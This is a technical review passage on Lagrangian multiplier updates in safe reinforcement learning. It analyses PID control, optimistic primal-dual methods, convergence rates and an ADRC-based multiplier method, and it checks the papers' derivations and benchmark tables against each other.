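The comparison with PID control is weak because Moskovitz and colleagues did not tune the PID gains. They list K_P = 0.95 and K_D = 0.9 and attribute both values to Stooke and colleagues. There, 0.95 and 0.9 were the weights of the moving averages, and K_P was 0.25 or 1 in the main comparison, so Moskovitz and colleagues may have mistaken the weights for gains. Even the right gains might not have suited these tasks, since the right size of λ depends on the reward scale.

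The other two baselines support specific parts of ReLOAD's design. On Reacher, applying the optimistic step to the network's weights earned a task reward of only 45, compared with 962 for ReLOAD, which is good evidence for comparing the old and new value networks on the same samples. The fixed multiplier did well on Reacher but went to opposite extremes elsewhere, earning no reward on Humanoid and a reward of 933 with a violation of 502 on Walker with the velocity constraint. The scalarization fallacy predicts these extremes, though the averaged multiplier may also have been a poor estimate of λ*.

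### Optimism for the multiplier alone

Making only the multiplier optimistic would be simpler, since the policy's training code could stay the same. PI control changes only the multiplier, and it damped the oscillations on four Safety Gym tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that, in the game xy, one optimistic player and one plain player do not converge. They suggest that this lemma may be connected to PID control's lack of a last-iterate guarantee. The lemma and the Safety Gym results are consistent once the calculation includes the order of the updates and the size of K_P.

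Let u be the violation and m = λ − λ*, and set the curvature a to zero. The policy's step is

u_{k+1} = u_k − η_p·m_k.

If the multiplier moves at the same moment, it has to use the old violations:

m_{k+1} = m_k + K_I·u_k + K_P(u_k − u_{k−1}).

Suppose that each update multiplies both u and m by a number r. Substituting this into the two equations gives

r³ − 2r² + (1 + η_p(K_I + K_P))r − η_p·K_P = 0.

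For small steps, one solution s is close to η_p·K_P and dies out almost at once. The other two are a complex pair, which describes the oscillation. Dividing the cubic by r − s gives their squared size,

|r|² = 1 + η_p(K_I + K_P) − 2s + s² ≈ 1 + η_p(K_I − K_P).

Each update multiplies the squared size of the swings by this factor, so the swings grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

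If the policy moves first and the multiplier responds to the new violation, the multiplier's step becomes

m_{k+1} = m_k + K_I·u_{k+1} + K_P(u_{k+1} − u_k),

and the equation for r is only quadratic:

r² − (2 − η_p(K_I + K_P))r + 1 − η_p·K_P = 0.

The two solutions multiply to 1 − η_p·K_P. As long as the cost oscillates, they are a complex pair, so this product is exactly |r|². (The cost oscillates when η_p(K_I + K_P)² is less than 4K_I.)

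The table shows the results for η_p = K_I = 0.1. The values in the columns for 100 updates come from the factor alone and leave out small differences in the starting phase.

| K_P | Simultaneous: factor for squared swings | Simultaneous: swings after 100 updates | Alternating: factor for squared swings | Alternating: swings after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0100 | 1.64 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
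| 0.1 (optimistic) | 1.0001 | 1.005 | 0.990 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.980 | 0.36 | 0.970 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.005 |

The second row is the case in the lemma. The lemma's proof assumes simultaneous updates and equal gains, and under those assumptions the optimistic multiplier cancels the outward spiral almost exactly. The swings grow by only 5% in 1,000 updates, which explains why the pair seems to cycle in the plot that accompanies the lemma. With alternating updates, the same one-sided optimism converges as fast as optimism for both players.

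A larger K_P also works with simultaneous updates. A standard stability test for cubics shows that the swings shrink exactly when

K_P(1 − η_p·K_P) > K_I.

This condition can never hold when the gains are equal, so the lemma is correct for every step size. But at η_p = K_I = 0.1, a K_P just over 1% above K_I is enough to satisfy it. Setting K_P to twice K_I gives about the same damping as making both players optimistic, without changing the policy's update. A K_P above about 9.9 violates the condition, and the swings grow again.

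The K_I in this factor comes from the one-update delay of simultaneous steps. Real measurement delays are longer, so K_P may have to be several times K_I to compensate. In some of the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, K_P was 1,000 times K_I, whereas the lemma uses equal gains.

This calculation leaves out noise, the projection at zero and training in which the policy takes many steps between multiplier updates. Taking many policy steps between updates can make a purely proportional remedy fail, as it did in the two-state problem with full best replies. The calculation therefore shows that the lemma is not evidence against PI control converging for neural policies, but it does not prove that PI control converges for them.

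### How fast the last policy converges

Proofs of last-iterate convergence for CMDPs differ in their assumptions and in how fast they show the method converges. Speed is usually measured by the number of iterations until the current policy's return is at most ε below the optimum and its constraint violation is at most ε. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves such convergence for a regularised method and an optimistic one. Both methods update the policy and the multiplier with the same constant step size η, so neither needs the multiplier to update more slowly than the policy.

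The regularised method adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on λ, both with weight τ. It also prevents any action's probability from falling to zero. The squared distance to the regularised saddle point is then at most

e^(−ητt) × (initial distance) + (a constant) × η/τ

after t iterations. The first term shrinks at a rate of ητ, and the second is a floor that remains. To get within ε of the true optimum, the proof sets τ proportional to ε², which keeps the bias small, and η proportional to ε⁴, which lowers the floor to about ε². The rate ητ is then only ε⁶, so the method needs roughly 1/ε⁶ iterations, and halving the error takes 64 times as many. The main assumption is a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. Apart from problem-dependent constants, the number of iterations hardly depends on the number of states or actions.

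In Popov's form, the optimistic method takes a prediction step using the gradient from the previous predicted point, then an actual step using the gradient at the new one. It needs no regularisation, so it has no bias. Its squared distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a fixed factor per iteration, so the number of iterations needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to log(1/ε).

The faster rate requires two more assumptions. Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, which excludes a robot that always starts at its charging dock. Any two optimal policies must also spend the same discounted share of time in each state. The two-state problem with its limit of one half satisfies this condition, but a robot with two equally good routes to its goal does not, because its optimal policies can pass through different states.

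The fixed factor can also be extremely close to 1. With ten equally likely starting states, four actions, γ = 0.9, a slack of 1, and a value of 1 for a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, the guaranteed reduction in the squared distance is less than one part in 10¹⁹ per iteration. In practice the method is much faster. In the experiments, the error fell steadily at step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, although the theorem allows no step above 0.125 in any problem with at least two actions.

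In one comparison with η = 0.1, the optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest return. The regularised method oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower return because of its bias. PID control did not oscillate, but its return was far from optimal. One problem is not enough to rank PID control against the other methods, especially since PID control's performance depends so much on its gains.

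The guarantees apply to the policy after enough iterations, and violations earlier in training can still be large. An extension eliminates the final violation by training with a slightly stricter limit, so that the remaining error stays within the original one, but it can also have large violations earlier in training.

### Results from 2026

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* improves on the regularised approach. It starts from dual descent, which finds the best policy for each λ before changing λ. An entropy bonus makes this policy unique, so a small change in λ no longer makes it jump from one extreme to the other as in the two-state problem. Dual descent is slow in practice because it needs an inner loop for every multiplier update. The paper therefore studies what happens when the inner loop has only K policy updates, and finds that about 1/ε^p iterations suffice, with

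p = 2 + 3/2^K,

provided that training begins with an accurate solution for the first λ. With one policy update per multiplier update, p is 3.5. A second lowers it to 2.75 and a third to 2.375, so most of the benefit of a full inner loop comes from the first few updates.

| Method | Policy updates needed for error ε | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised method of 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
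| One policy update per multiplier update, any start | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| One policy update, accurate first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |
| Dual descent with a full inner loop | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The table omits logarithmic factors. None of the three newer results requires every state to be a possible starting state. The 2026 paper lists this requirement for the 2023 regularised method too. However, the theorem for that method does not state it, and the 2023 paper presents its absence as an advantage.

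In the paper's general algorithm, the final policy comes from one more round of training at the final λ. The guarantee for dual descent therefore covers a policy produced after the main run, so it gives even less information about violations during training than a guarantee for that run's policies would.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of optimistic updates for language-model fine-tuning. It treats the model as a policy that chooses a response to each prompt. The objective is a learned score for qualities such as helpfulness, with constraints on other scores such as harmlessness. A KL divergence penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. Both the policy and the multipliers take a prediction step and then an actual step.

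Li and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence when the policy can be any distribution over responses. They assume that scores are bounded, that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, and that the starting model gives every response a positive probability. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy comes close to the optimum, with a remaining gap that depends on estimation errors and on how well the network can represent the best distribution.

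They motivate optimism by showing that plain updates diverge in a bilinear game, and conclude that the same may happen in fine-tuning. But the bilinear game has no curvature, while the KL penalty gives the policy's objective some. In the model with one cost and one multiplier, simultaneous plain steps multiply the squared swings by 1 − η_p(a − K_I), so small steps converge whenever K_I is below the curvature a. Optimism would therefore help most when the KL penalty is weak or the multiplier moves quickly.

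## Disturbance observers and gradually tightened limits

The update rules in earlier sections compare the cost with a fixed limit d, even when an untrained policy starts far above it. Zhang and colleagues instead start the limit at the policy's initial cost and gradually move it to d. They combine this moving limit with a disturbance observer, which estimates the part of the change in cost that is not due to the multiplier. Both ideas come from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method from 1998. *A Parameter Formula Connecting PID and ADRC* (Zhong, Huang and Guo, 2019) showed that ADRC is closely related to PID control.

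### The reference path

The moving limit r(t) obeys

r″ = −2c_r·r′ − c_r²(r − d),

where c_r sets its speed. This is a mass on a spring with a damping ratio of exactly 1. If the cost starts at J₀ with no trend, the solution is

r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + c_r·t)e^(−c_r·t).

For an initial cost of 60, a limit of 25 and c_r = 0.1, with time measured in updates, the path is:

| Update | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
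|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving limit | 60.0 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 25.6 |

The moving limit starts flat, falls fastest at update 10 (by 1.3 per update) and then levels off. For a robot that starts at a cost of 5, the moving limit instead rises from 5 to 25, so it is at first stricter than the real limit.

The full formula adds v·t·e^(−c_r·t), where v is the initial slope of the cost. Setting v to zero would be safer when the cost estimates are noisy. If each estimate has a typical error of 6.7, a slope computed from two of them has an error of about 9.5, which can shift the path by up to 35.

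### The observer

Zhang and colleagues model the cost with the equation

J_C″ = f − λ,

where f stands for everything except the multiplier: the policy's own learning, noise and errors in the model. (Their main text has +λ, which would make a penalty raise the cost, but an appendix corrects the sign.) If the cost accelerates by 0.5 while λ is 1.2, then f must be 1.7. The observer moves its estimate f̂ towards this value at a speed set by the observer gain ω_o:

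f̂′ = ω_o(J_C″ + λ − f̂).

With e = J_C − r for the distance from the path, the multiplier is

λ = f̂ + k_ap·e + k_ad·e′ − r″.

The first term cancels the estimated disturbance, the next two bring the cost back to the path, and the last, −r″, makes the cost follow the path's curve. In the example above, −r″ adds 0.35 at the start and reaches zero at update 10.

Inserting this λ into the observer's equation removes f̂ from the right-hand side:

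f̂′ = ω_o(e″ + k_ad·e′ + k_ap·e).

Since the path starts at the cost's own value and slope, e and e′ are zero at first. Integrating gives f̂ as a weighted sum of e, e′ and the integral of e, and the update becomes

λ = K_P·e + K_I∫e + K_D·e′ − r″,

where

- K_P = k_ap + ω_o·k_ad
- K_I = ω_o·k_ap
- K_D = k_ad + ω_o.

This is PID control with a moving set point and three gains that all rise with ω_o. The observer adds no information that a PID controller lacks. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, an ADRC controller and a PID controller with matching gains produced the same curves. The multiplier method differs from ordinary PID control in the path, the −r″ term and a rule for changing ω_o during training.

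The printed algorithm keeps the integral, the derivative and λ nonnegative, as Stooke and colleagues did. It also computes K_D as k_ap + ω_o, which does not match the derivation.

### What the theorems establish

The main theorem compares two estimates of f. One is the observer's f̂, and the other is the integral term alone, K_I∫e. At every frequency f̂ has the smaller error, and for a slowly changing disturbance the ratio of the two errors approaches

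k_ap/(k_ap + ω_o·k_ad).

Zhong and colleagues also show that the integral term equals f̂ passed through a further second-order filter, so it lags behind f̂.

Both estimates belong to the same controller, and the integral term is one part of f̂, so the theorem does not compare ADRC with a separate run under plain gradient ascent or with a well-tuned PID controller. The size of the advantage also depends on the gains. Zhong and colleagues used k_ap = k_ad = 4 and ω_o = 10 in their simulations, which gives a ratio of 0.09. Zhang and colleagues list k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, which at ω_o = 1 gives a ratio of 0.91, an improvement of only 9%.

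A second result says that the cost converges to d if ω_o exceeds a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues describe this convergence as free of oscillation, but their own gains contradict that description. If f is constant, the distance from the path has an oscillating component with damping ratio

ζ = k_ad/(2√k_ap),

whatever the value of ω_o. For the listed gains ζ is 0.016. The modelled cost would swing with a period of about 20 updates, and each cycle would be only 10% smaller than the last.

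These results all concern the surrogate equation, which seems to describe training poorly. In the one-variable model from earlier sections, λ changes the speed of the cost, but in the surrogate it changes the acceleration. With a constant f, the surrogate predicts growing oscillations under PI control at any gains, yet PI control damped the cost on four Safety Gym tasks. The surrogate also predicts that the PID baseline (K_P = 0.1, K_I = K_D = 0.01) is unstable, because stability requires K_P·K_D to exceed K_I. Real policies must therefore supply damping that the surrogate includes only implicitly, in f.

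Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove that individual episodes are safe or that the policy converges. They try to link the surrogate to real training by bounding how much one policy update can change the cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and their limit of 0.02 on policy change, that bound is 40 times the highest possible cost, so every possible change falls within it.

### Estimating the gain from noisy costs

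The lower bound on ω_o depends on how sensitive f is to the cost and to its slope. Nobody knows these sensitivities in advance, so the program estimates them during training. For the first, it takes the largest value so far of

|change in J_C″| / |change in J_C|

between successive updates, and the second has the change in slope as its denominator.

The numerator is a third difference of the measured cost, which amplifies noise. If the true cost is constant and each estimate has an independent error of 6.7, the numerator is typically 30 and the denominator 9.5. Their ratio, about 3.2, comes entirely from noise. Larger batches don't help because they shrink both numbers by the same factor. Smoothing the costs with a weight of 0.95 on the old average only lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

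Taking the maximum makes this worse. Over 200 updates, there is roughly an 80% chance that some pair of successive estimates differs by less than 0.1. With a numerator of 30, that pair would give a sensitivity of at least 300, and the maximum would stay at least that high for all later updates.

One part of the lower bound on ω_o is (L₁ − k_ap)/k_ad, where L₁ is the first sensitivity. Even the noise-only L₁ of 3.2 requires ω_o to exceed 310 at the listed gains, which makes K_I about 31. If an agent's cost were 1 above the path, λ would rise by 31 in a single update. The published agents did learn, so the actual program probably limits ω_o in some way that the paper doesn't describe. The rule also measures the cost's total acceleration instead of f, so abrupt changes in λ can push the gain up.

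### Ablation and sensitivity

The ablation removes one part at a time. These are the results for PPO on RacecarGoal, in which a racing car drives to goals among hazards, with a limit of 25:

| Version | Violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.1% | 21.2 |
| Without the reference path | 65.4% | 36.4 |
| Without the adaptive observer gain | 54.1% | 34.7 |
| PID control | 79.3% | 46.4 |
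| Gradient ascent | 84.4% | 53.4 |

The adaptive gain and the moving limit both seem to help, but it is unclear which helps more, because an appendix table and the text beside it give opposite labels to the two middle rows. The version without the adaptive gain uses the PID baseline's gains, so comparing it with PID control isolates the effect of the moving limit. The moving limit alone lowered the rate by 14 or 25 points, depending on which labels are right.

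The ablation tables don't show how much results varied across random seeds. In the paper's five-seed comparison on the same task, the full method averaged 47.1% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points, which is as large as some of the differences in the table. On CarButton with PPO, every version exceeded the limit in more than 92% of episodes, and one reduced version did slightly better than the full method.

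The full method's average cost of 21.2 is also lower than accurate tracking of its moving limit would produce. Over the run's 200 updates of 20 episodes each, a path that starts above 25 averages more than 25, and even one that starts at zero cost with no initial slope averages 22.5. The agent therefore spent much of its training below this limit, so some of the reduction in violations probably came from extra caution. The paper plots reward curves for the ablation but gives no reward figures in its tables, so the reward lost to that caution is hard to quantify.

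Zhang and colleagues also varied each parameter separately. The violation rates with PPO were:

| Parameter | Value | RacecarGoal | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_r | 0.05 | 34.4% | 44.7% |
| | 0.1 | 33.1% | 16.3% |
| | 0.15 | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| | 0.2 | 49.0% | 12.3% |
| | 0.25 | 62.8% | 34.0% |
| k_ap | 0.01 | 20.4% | 42.8% |
| | 0.1 | 33.1% | 16.3% |
| | 1 | 70.0% | 86.1% |
| k_ad | 0.01 | 33.1% | 16.3% |
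| | 0.1 | 48.6% | 15.1% |
| | 1 | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| PID control | | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| Gradient ascent | | 84.4% | 46.4% |

At k_ap = 1, the rate on RacecarGoal rises to 70.0%, which removes most of the advantage over PID control. On CarPush the same value is worse than both baselines. The surrogate predicts this direction, since a larger k_ap lowers the damping ratio. But it also predicts that raising k_ad to 1 would stop the oscillation, and on RacecarGoal the rate went up instead. (The 20.4% is doubtful. An appendix gives 23.8% for the same setting and lists the 20.4% under another algorithm and task.)

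The CarPush column for c_r jumps from 16.3% to 56.7%, then falls to 12.3%. A smooth change in the path is unlikely to cause that, so differences between runs probably explain much of it. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid fragile tuning. In their CarPush tests, PID control's rate ranged from 50.6% to 99.8% as K_D varied, while their method's ranged from 16.3% to 86.1% as k_ap varied. Their method's best setting is better than PID control's, but the method still needs tuning.

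In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added noise while training a simulated swimmer with TRPO, a relative of PPO. As the noise level rose from 0 to 5, the violation rate fell from 11.3% to 5.9%, but average reward dropped from 35.7 to 16.2. At a noise level of 10, the violation rate rose to 24.0% and the reward fell further, to 12.4. They call this robust, but the falling reward suggests that noise makes the controller too cautious, which would happen if its gain grew with the noise. The PID result appears to come from a run without noise, so the test doesn't establish which method handles noise better.

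### The price of a gradual limit

A path that starts above d permits violations of the true limit by design. The total it permits is the area between r(t) and d,

2(J₀ − d)/c_r,

or 700 in the example. With 20 episodes per update, that is 14,000 extra steps inside hazards. By comparison, gradient ascent with K_I = 0.01 needs a net violation of only 100 to raise λ from 0 to 1.

Some of those violations would occur anyway, because an untrained robot cannot cut its cost from 60 to 25 at once. The moving limit adds harm only when the agent could have improved faster than the limit tightened. It prevents windup only when the policy can keep up with it. If the cost follows the limit down, the integral stays near zero. If the robot learns nothing for 100 updates and stays at 60, the integral term at K_I = 0.01 still reaches 28, compared with 35 under a fixed limit. Accepting extra violations to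 reduce windup is easy in a simulator but hard to justify on equipment that people stand next to.

Other methods schedule the limit more simply. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts at a multiple η of the limit and lowers it linearly. With η = 2.4, the limit falls from 60 to 25, and a schedule of 40 updates permits the same total excess of 700. According to the paper, the limit starts loose because early cost predictions are too inaccurate to base penalties on, and because an agent that settles in a safe region too soon may never learn the task. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) trains in stages. The first stage doesn't limit state-constraint violations, and the policy's violations in that stage determine the limit for the second.

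A gradually tightened limit can also serve a purpose unrelated to overshoot, which is to let training start with a policy that can't yet meet the final limit. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) trains walking robots with a barrier penalty that requires the policy to be within the limit already, so it loosens the limit to fit the current policy. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) gives the agent reward only if a whole episode stays within its budget. An untrained agent would rarely get any reward under a tight budget, so it makes sense to start with a loose one.

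In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues criticise the Lagrangian method for acting only after a violation and instead propose a penalty that starts earlier.

### Gains that shrink with variance

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also applies a penalty before the average cost reaches the limit. Its multiplier is positive when

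c + m > d,

where c is the average cost of the batch and m is a second average that gives more weight to high-reward episodes. If every episode costs the same, the penalty starts at 12.5 for a limit of 25.

The method also adapts its gain. When the cost signal changes, λ changes by that amount times

β/(1 + βV),

where β sets the regularisation strength and V grows with the variance of cost between episodes. With β = 0.04, the gain is 0.04 when all episodes cost the same and 0.02 when V is 25. Batch averages are less reliable when episodes differ widely, so a smaller response is sensible there. The ADRC rule can do the reverse, since noise raises its estimate of the required gain.

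But the early penalty introduces a bias. The cost settles exactly at the limit only if β equals λ*/m, with m evaluated at the solution. For λ* = 1 and m = 25, β would have to be 0.04, and a designer who doesn't know λ* can't compute this value.

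## How much damping reduces violations in benchmark comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC beyond PPO by running it, PID control and the plain multiplier with four learning algorithms. PPO and TRPO learn only from their latest episodes, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse older, stored experience. The twelve tasks combine three robots (a car, a racing car and an ant) with four jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box and circling). Each combination had a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds, and each run lasted 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes.

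### Three updates under four algorithms

The paper's main table covers two of the tasks. The violation rate is the share of episodes that violate the constraint, and the figure after ± is its spread over seeds.

| Algorithm | Update | CarPush: rate (%) | Magnitude | Mean cost | RacecarGoal: rate (%) | Magnitude | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Plain | 68.5 ± 19.0 | 21.5 | 43.4 | 80.9 ± 19.2 | 31.2 | 54.2 |
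| | PID | 62.4 ± 10.7 | 12.4 | 33.7 | 72.3 ± 25.0 | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| | ADRC | 42.2 ± 15.3 | 11.7 | 29.2 | 47.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 | 30.1 |
| TRPO | Plain | 54.9 ± 6.7 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 64.3 ± 23.4 | 22.9 | 43.7 |
| | PID | 44.8 ± 2.8 | 7.3 | 25.8 | 49.3 ± 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.9 |
| | ADRC | 29.1 ± 3.7 | 3.4 | 20.5 | 34.0 ± 8.1 | 6.2 | 22.0 |
| DDPG | Plain | 65.5 ± 4.6 | 12.5 | 35.0 | 71.4 ± 9.5 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
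| | PID | 52.4 ± 0.1 | 7.3 | 28.4 | 72.1 ± 4.1 | 17.9 | 40.3 |
| | ADRC | 47.4 ± 1.9 | 2.9 | 21.6 | 68.4 ± 5.8 | 17.8 | 39.4 |
| TD3 | Plain | 80.9 ± 5.9 | 20.7 | 43.4 | 75.3 ± 2.1 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| | PID | 70.5 ± 10.4 | 17.0 | 38.9 | 73.3 ± 6.1 | 19.2 | 41.6 |
| | ADRC | 40.6 ± 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.7 | 71.2 ± 3.0 | 17.6 | 39.7 |

PID control lowered the violation rate by 2 to 15 points in seven of the eight algorithm-task pairs, all except DDPG on RacecarGoal. ADRC had the lowest rate in all eight.

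Five seeds are few for spreads this wide. With PPO on CarPush, PID's rate is 6.1 points below the plain multiplier's, but the standard error of that difference is 9.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 10.1-point difference with TRPO is better evidence because it is about three times its standard error. ADRC's lead over PID is 2.4 standard errors with PPO and 7.5 with TRPO.

The paper defines magnitude as the average excess over violating episodes only, but the magnitudes above fit an average over all episodes, with safe episodes counted as zero. With plain DDPG on RacecarGoal, 71.4% of episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25. If their average excess were 18.5, the mean cost could be at most 25 + 0.714 × 18.5, or 38.2, but the table lists 40.8.

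### Baselines that change between tables

An appendix repeats the CarPush figures for TRPO, DDPG and TD3 under the heading CarGoal, and it swaps the plain and PID rows for DDPG and TD3. If the appendix has the right labels, PID control raised DDPG's violation rate from 52.4% to 65.5% instead of lowering it. In the appendix's separate CarPush results for DDPG, the plain and PID rows are identical, including the standard deviations. Independent runs would not produce that, so one row is probably a copying error.

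The PPO baselines also change in the parameter sensitivity tables, where the plain multiplier has a violation rate of 46.4% on CarPush and PID control has 67.3%, the reverse of their order in the main table. The sensitivity tables almost certainly report single runs, because every violation rate in them is, to rounding, a whole multiple of 0.025%, or one episode in 4,000. Averages over five seeds would usually fall between these multiples, as they do in the main table. The plain multiplier's rate varies by 19 points from seed to seed, so it can be lower than PID control's in one run even though it is higher on average.

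### Averages over eight tasks

Two tasks are a small sample of the twelve, so the next table averages the appendix results over all eight tasks with the car and the racing car. It omits the ant tasks because they had few violations to reduce. With the plain multiplier, fewer than 6% of episodes broke the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of ant task and algorithm.

| Algorithm | Rate, plain (%) | Rate, PID (%) | Rate, ADRC (%) | Magnitude, plain | Magnitude, PID | Magnitude, ADRC |
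|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 70.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 32.3 | 29.8 | 15.2 |
| TRPO | 58.9 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| DDPG | 61.3 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| TD3 | 63.0 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 | 13.9 |

With PPO, PID control hardly changed the violation rate and reduced the magnitude by 8%, but on RacecarPush it raised the rate from 57.9% to 70.8%. With TRPO, it reduced the rate by 13% and the magnitude by 28%. The results show no clear effect with DDPG and TD3, because the slight increases become slight decreases if the main table's labels for the disputed rows are correct.

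ADRC reduced the violation rate by more than a third and roughly halved the magnitude of violations with PPO and TRPO, but had much less effect with DDPG. Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in violation rate and 89% in magnitude, but these are the best individual cases, and reductions on a new task are likely to be smaller. The paper lists multiplier gains only for PPO and TRPO, so it is hard to tell whether DDPG and TD3 respond poorly to any multiplier or whether the gains didn't suit them.

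### Slow enforcement and oscillation

These results reveal something about the baselines that the violation rates hide. Since magnitude is the average excess over all episodes, the mean cost equals 25 plus the magnitude minus the average shortfall, where the shortfall is how far an episode stays below the limit. The shortfall follows by subtraction:

| Algorithm and task | Plain: excess | Plain: shortfall | PID: excess | PID: shortfall | ADRC: excess | ADRC: shortfall |
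|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 21.5 | 3.1 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 31.2 | 1.9 | 27.1 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 22.9 | 4.2 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 |

If a cost swings evenly around the limit, its excess and shortfall are about equal, and damping should shrink both. With the plain multiplier and PPO, the excess is 7 to 16 times the shortfall. Those agents spent most of training above the limit, and oscillation around it was a minor part of their violations. As the update improves, the excess shrinks but the shortfall grows, as it would if the whole cost curve moved down.

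The comparison therefore measures how quickly each update enforces the limit at least as much as how well it damps. A faster plain multiplier might have closed part of the gap. The plain runs used a step size of 0.035 and made about 200 multiplier updates. If the program updated λ with Adam, as many programs do, λ could rise by only about 0.035 per update and would need at least 114 of the 200 updates to reach a λ* of 4.

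### Why half the episodes can still violate the limit

Even perfect damping would not bring the violation rate near zero, because it would hold only the average episode cost at the limit of 25. Costs vary between episodes because layouts and actions are random. If they are spread symmetrically around the average, half of all episodes exceed the limit.

In the CarPush columns, ADRC with DDPG broke the limit in 47.4% of episodes, only 5 points less than PID control, but the magnitude of its violations was 60% smaller (2.9 instead of 7.3). Once the average cost is near the limit, magnitude is a much better measure of damping than the violation rate. A rate far below half usually means that the agent is keeping some distance from the limit, as with ADRC and TRPO, which had a rate of 29.1% at a mean cost of 20.5.

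Episode costs are often skewed, with many cheap episodes and a few very expensive ones. Fewer than half then exceed the average, but the expensive ones exceed it by a lot. *Saute RL*, which gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an extra input, measured this on a car-driving task:

| Update | Task return | Mean cost | Cost exceeded by 1 episode in 10 | Cost exceeded by 1 episode in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
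| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Plain multiplier, TRPO | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID control, TRPO | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Remaining budget as input | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In these results from *Saute RL* (2022), PID control had a lower mean cost than the other multiplier method but a higher cost in its worst 1% of episodes. The controller receives only the average cost, so the higher cost in those episodes is not a failure of the controller. A designer who needs nearly every episode to be safe has to change the constraint as well as the update rule.

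Lowering the target is the simplest such change, but it can greatly reduce the return. Suppose the average of a 20-episode batch has a typical error of 6.7, as in an earlier example. To keep 95% of batch averages under 25, the true average has to be about 11 lower, at 14. In the model with one cost and one multiplier, lowering the cost from 25 to 14 reduces the return by 26%, from 87.5 to 64.4.

### The price in return

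The main comparison reports rewards only as curves. Zhang and colleagues give reward figures for two velocity tasks, Swimmer and Hopper. These training results compare PID control with ADRC and leave out the plain multiplier:

| Task and algorithm | Rate, PID (%) | Rate, ADRC (%) | Mean cost, PID | Mean cost, ADRC | Reward, PID | Reward, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, PPO | 28.3 | 7.0 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
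| Swimmer, TRPO | 35.4 | 11.3 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 27.7 | 35.7 |
| Hopper, PPO | 40.3 | 17.4 | 23.9 | 17.4 | 1,366 | 1,156 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 39.3 | 0.9 | 24.4 | 12.0 | 1,448 | 1,081 |

Average reward during training fell by 11% to 25% in three of the four cases and rose in the fourth. The rates are again multiples of one in 4,000, so each row probably compares two single runs. PID control already kept the mean cost just under the limit on these tasks. On Hopper with TRPO, ADRC almost eliminated violations by keeping cost below half the limit, and reward fell by a quarter. PID control with a cost limit of 12 might have achieved similar results, but the paper does not test this.

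ADRC looks better when the final policies are compared. On Hopper, its final reward was higher than PID's with both algorithms (1,520 against 1,466, and 1,384 against 1,038), and its constraint cost was lower. But adding ADRC can also reduce the final reward. The same paper added it to RCPO, a 2018 method that learns its multiplier by gradient ascent. On HalfCheetah, another running task, violations during training fell from 18.3% of episodes to none. The final policies with and without ADRC both met the limit on average, but the final reward was 29% lower with ADRC (1,642 against 2,297). The exact size of this loss is uncertain because the experiment used three seeds and the results had large spreads.

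In a case study on CarCircle, Zhang and colleagues trained one TRPO agent with each update and ran each agent for a single episode of 5,000 steps. The plain agent drove an ellipse that avoided the side walls but left the permitted circle, and it earned the highest reward with 496 violations. The PID agent stayed in the circle more but often crossed the walls, with 320 violations. The ADRC agent had the fewest, 132, which is still slightly over the allowance of 125 that a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps would give.

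There is less evidence that PID control alone lowers return. In the *Saute RL* results, the plain and PID agents earned the same return. In the next comparison, their best returns were similar where both reached the limit.

### Fixed multipliers and a slow controller

Spoor and colleagues first measured λ*, the fixed multiplier value at which cost met the limit. They tested 25 values of λ on each of four tasks for a point robot, for a total of 1,000 runs of 10 million steps each. λ* increased from circling to goals to buttons, but was lower for pushing than for buttons. They had ranked pushing as the hardest task, so difficulty did not reliably predict λ*.

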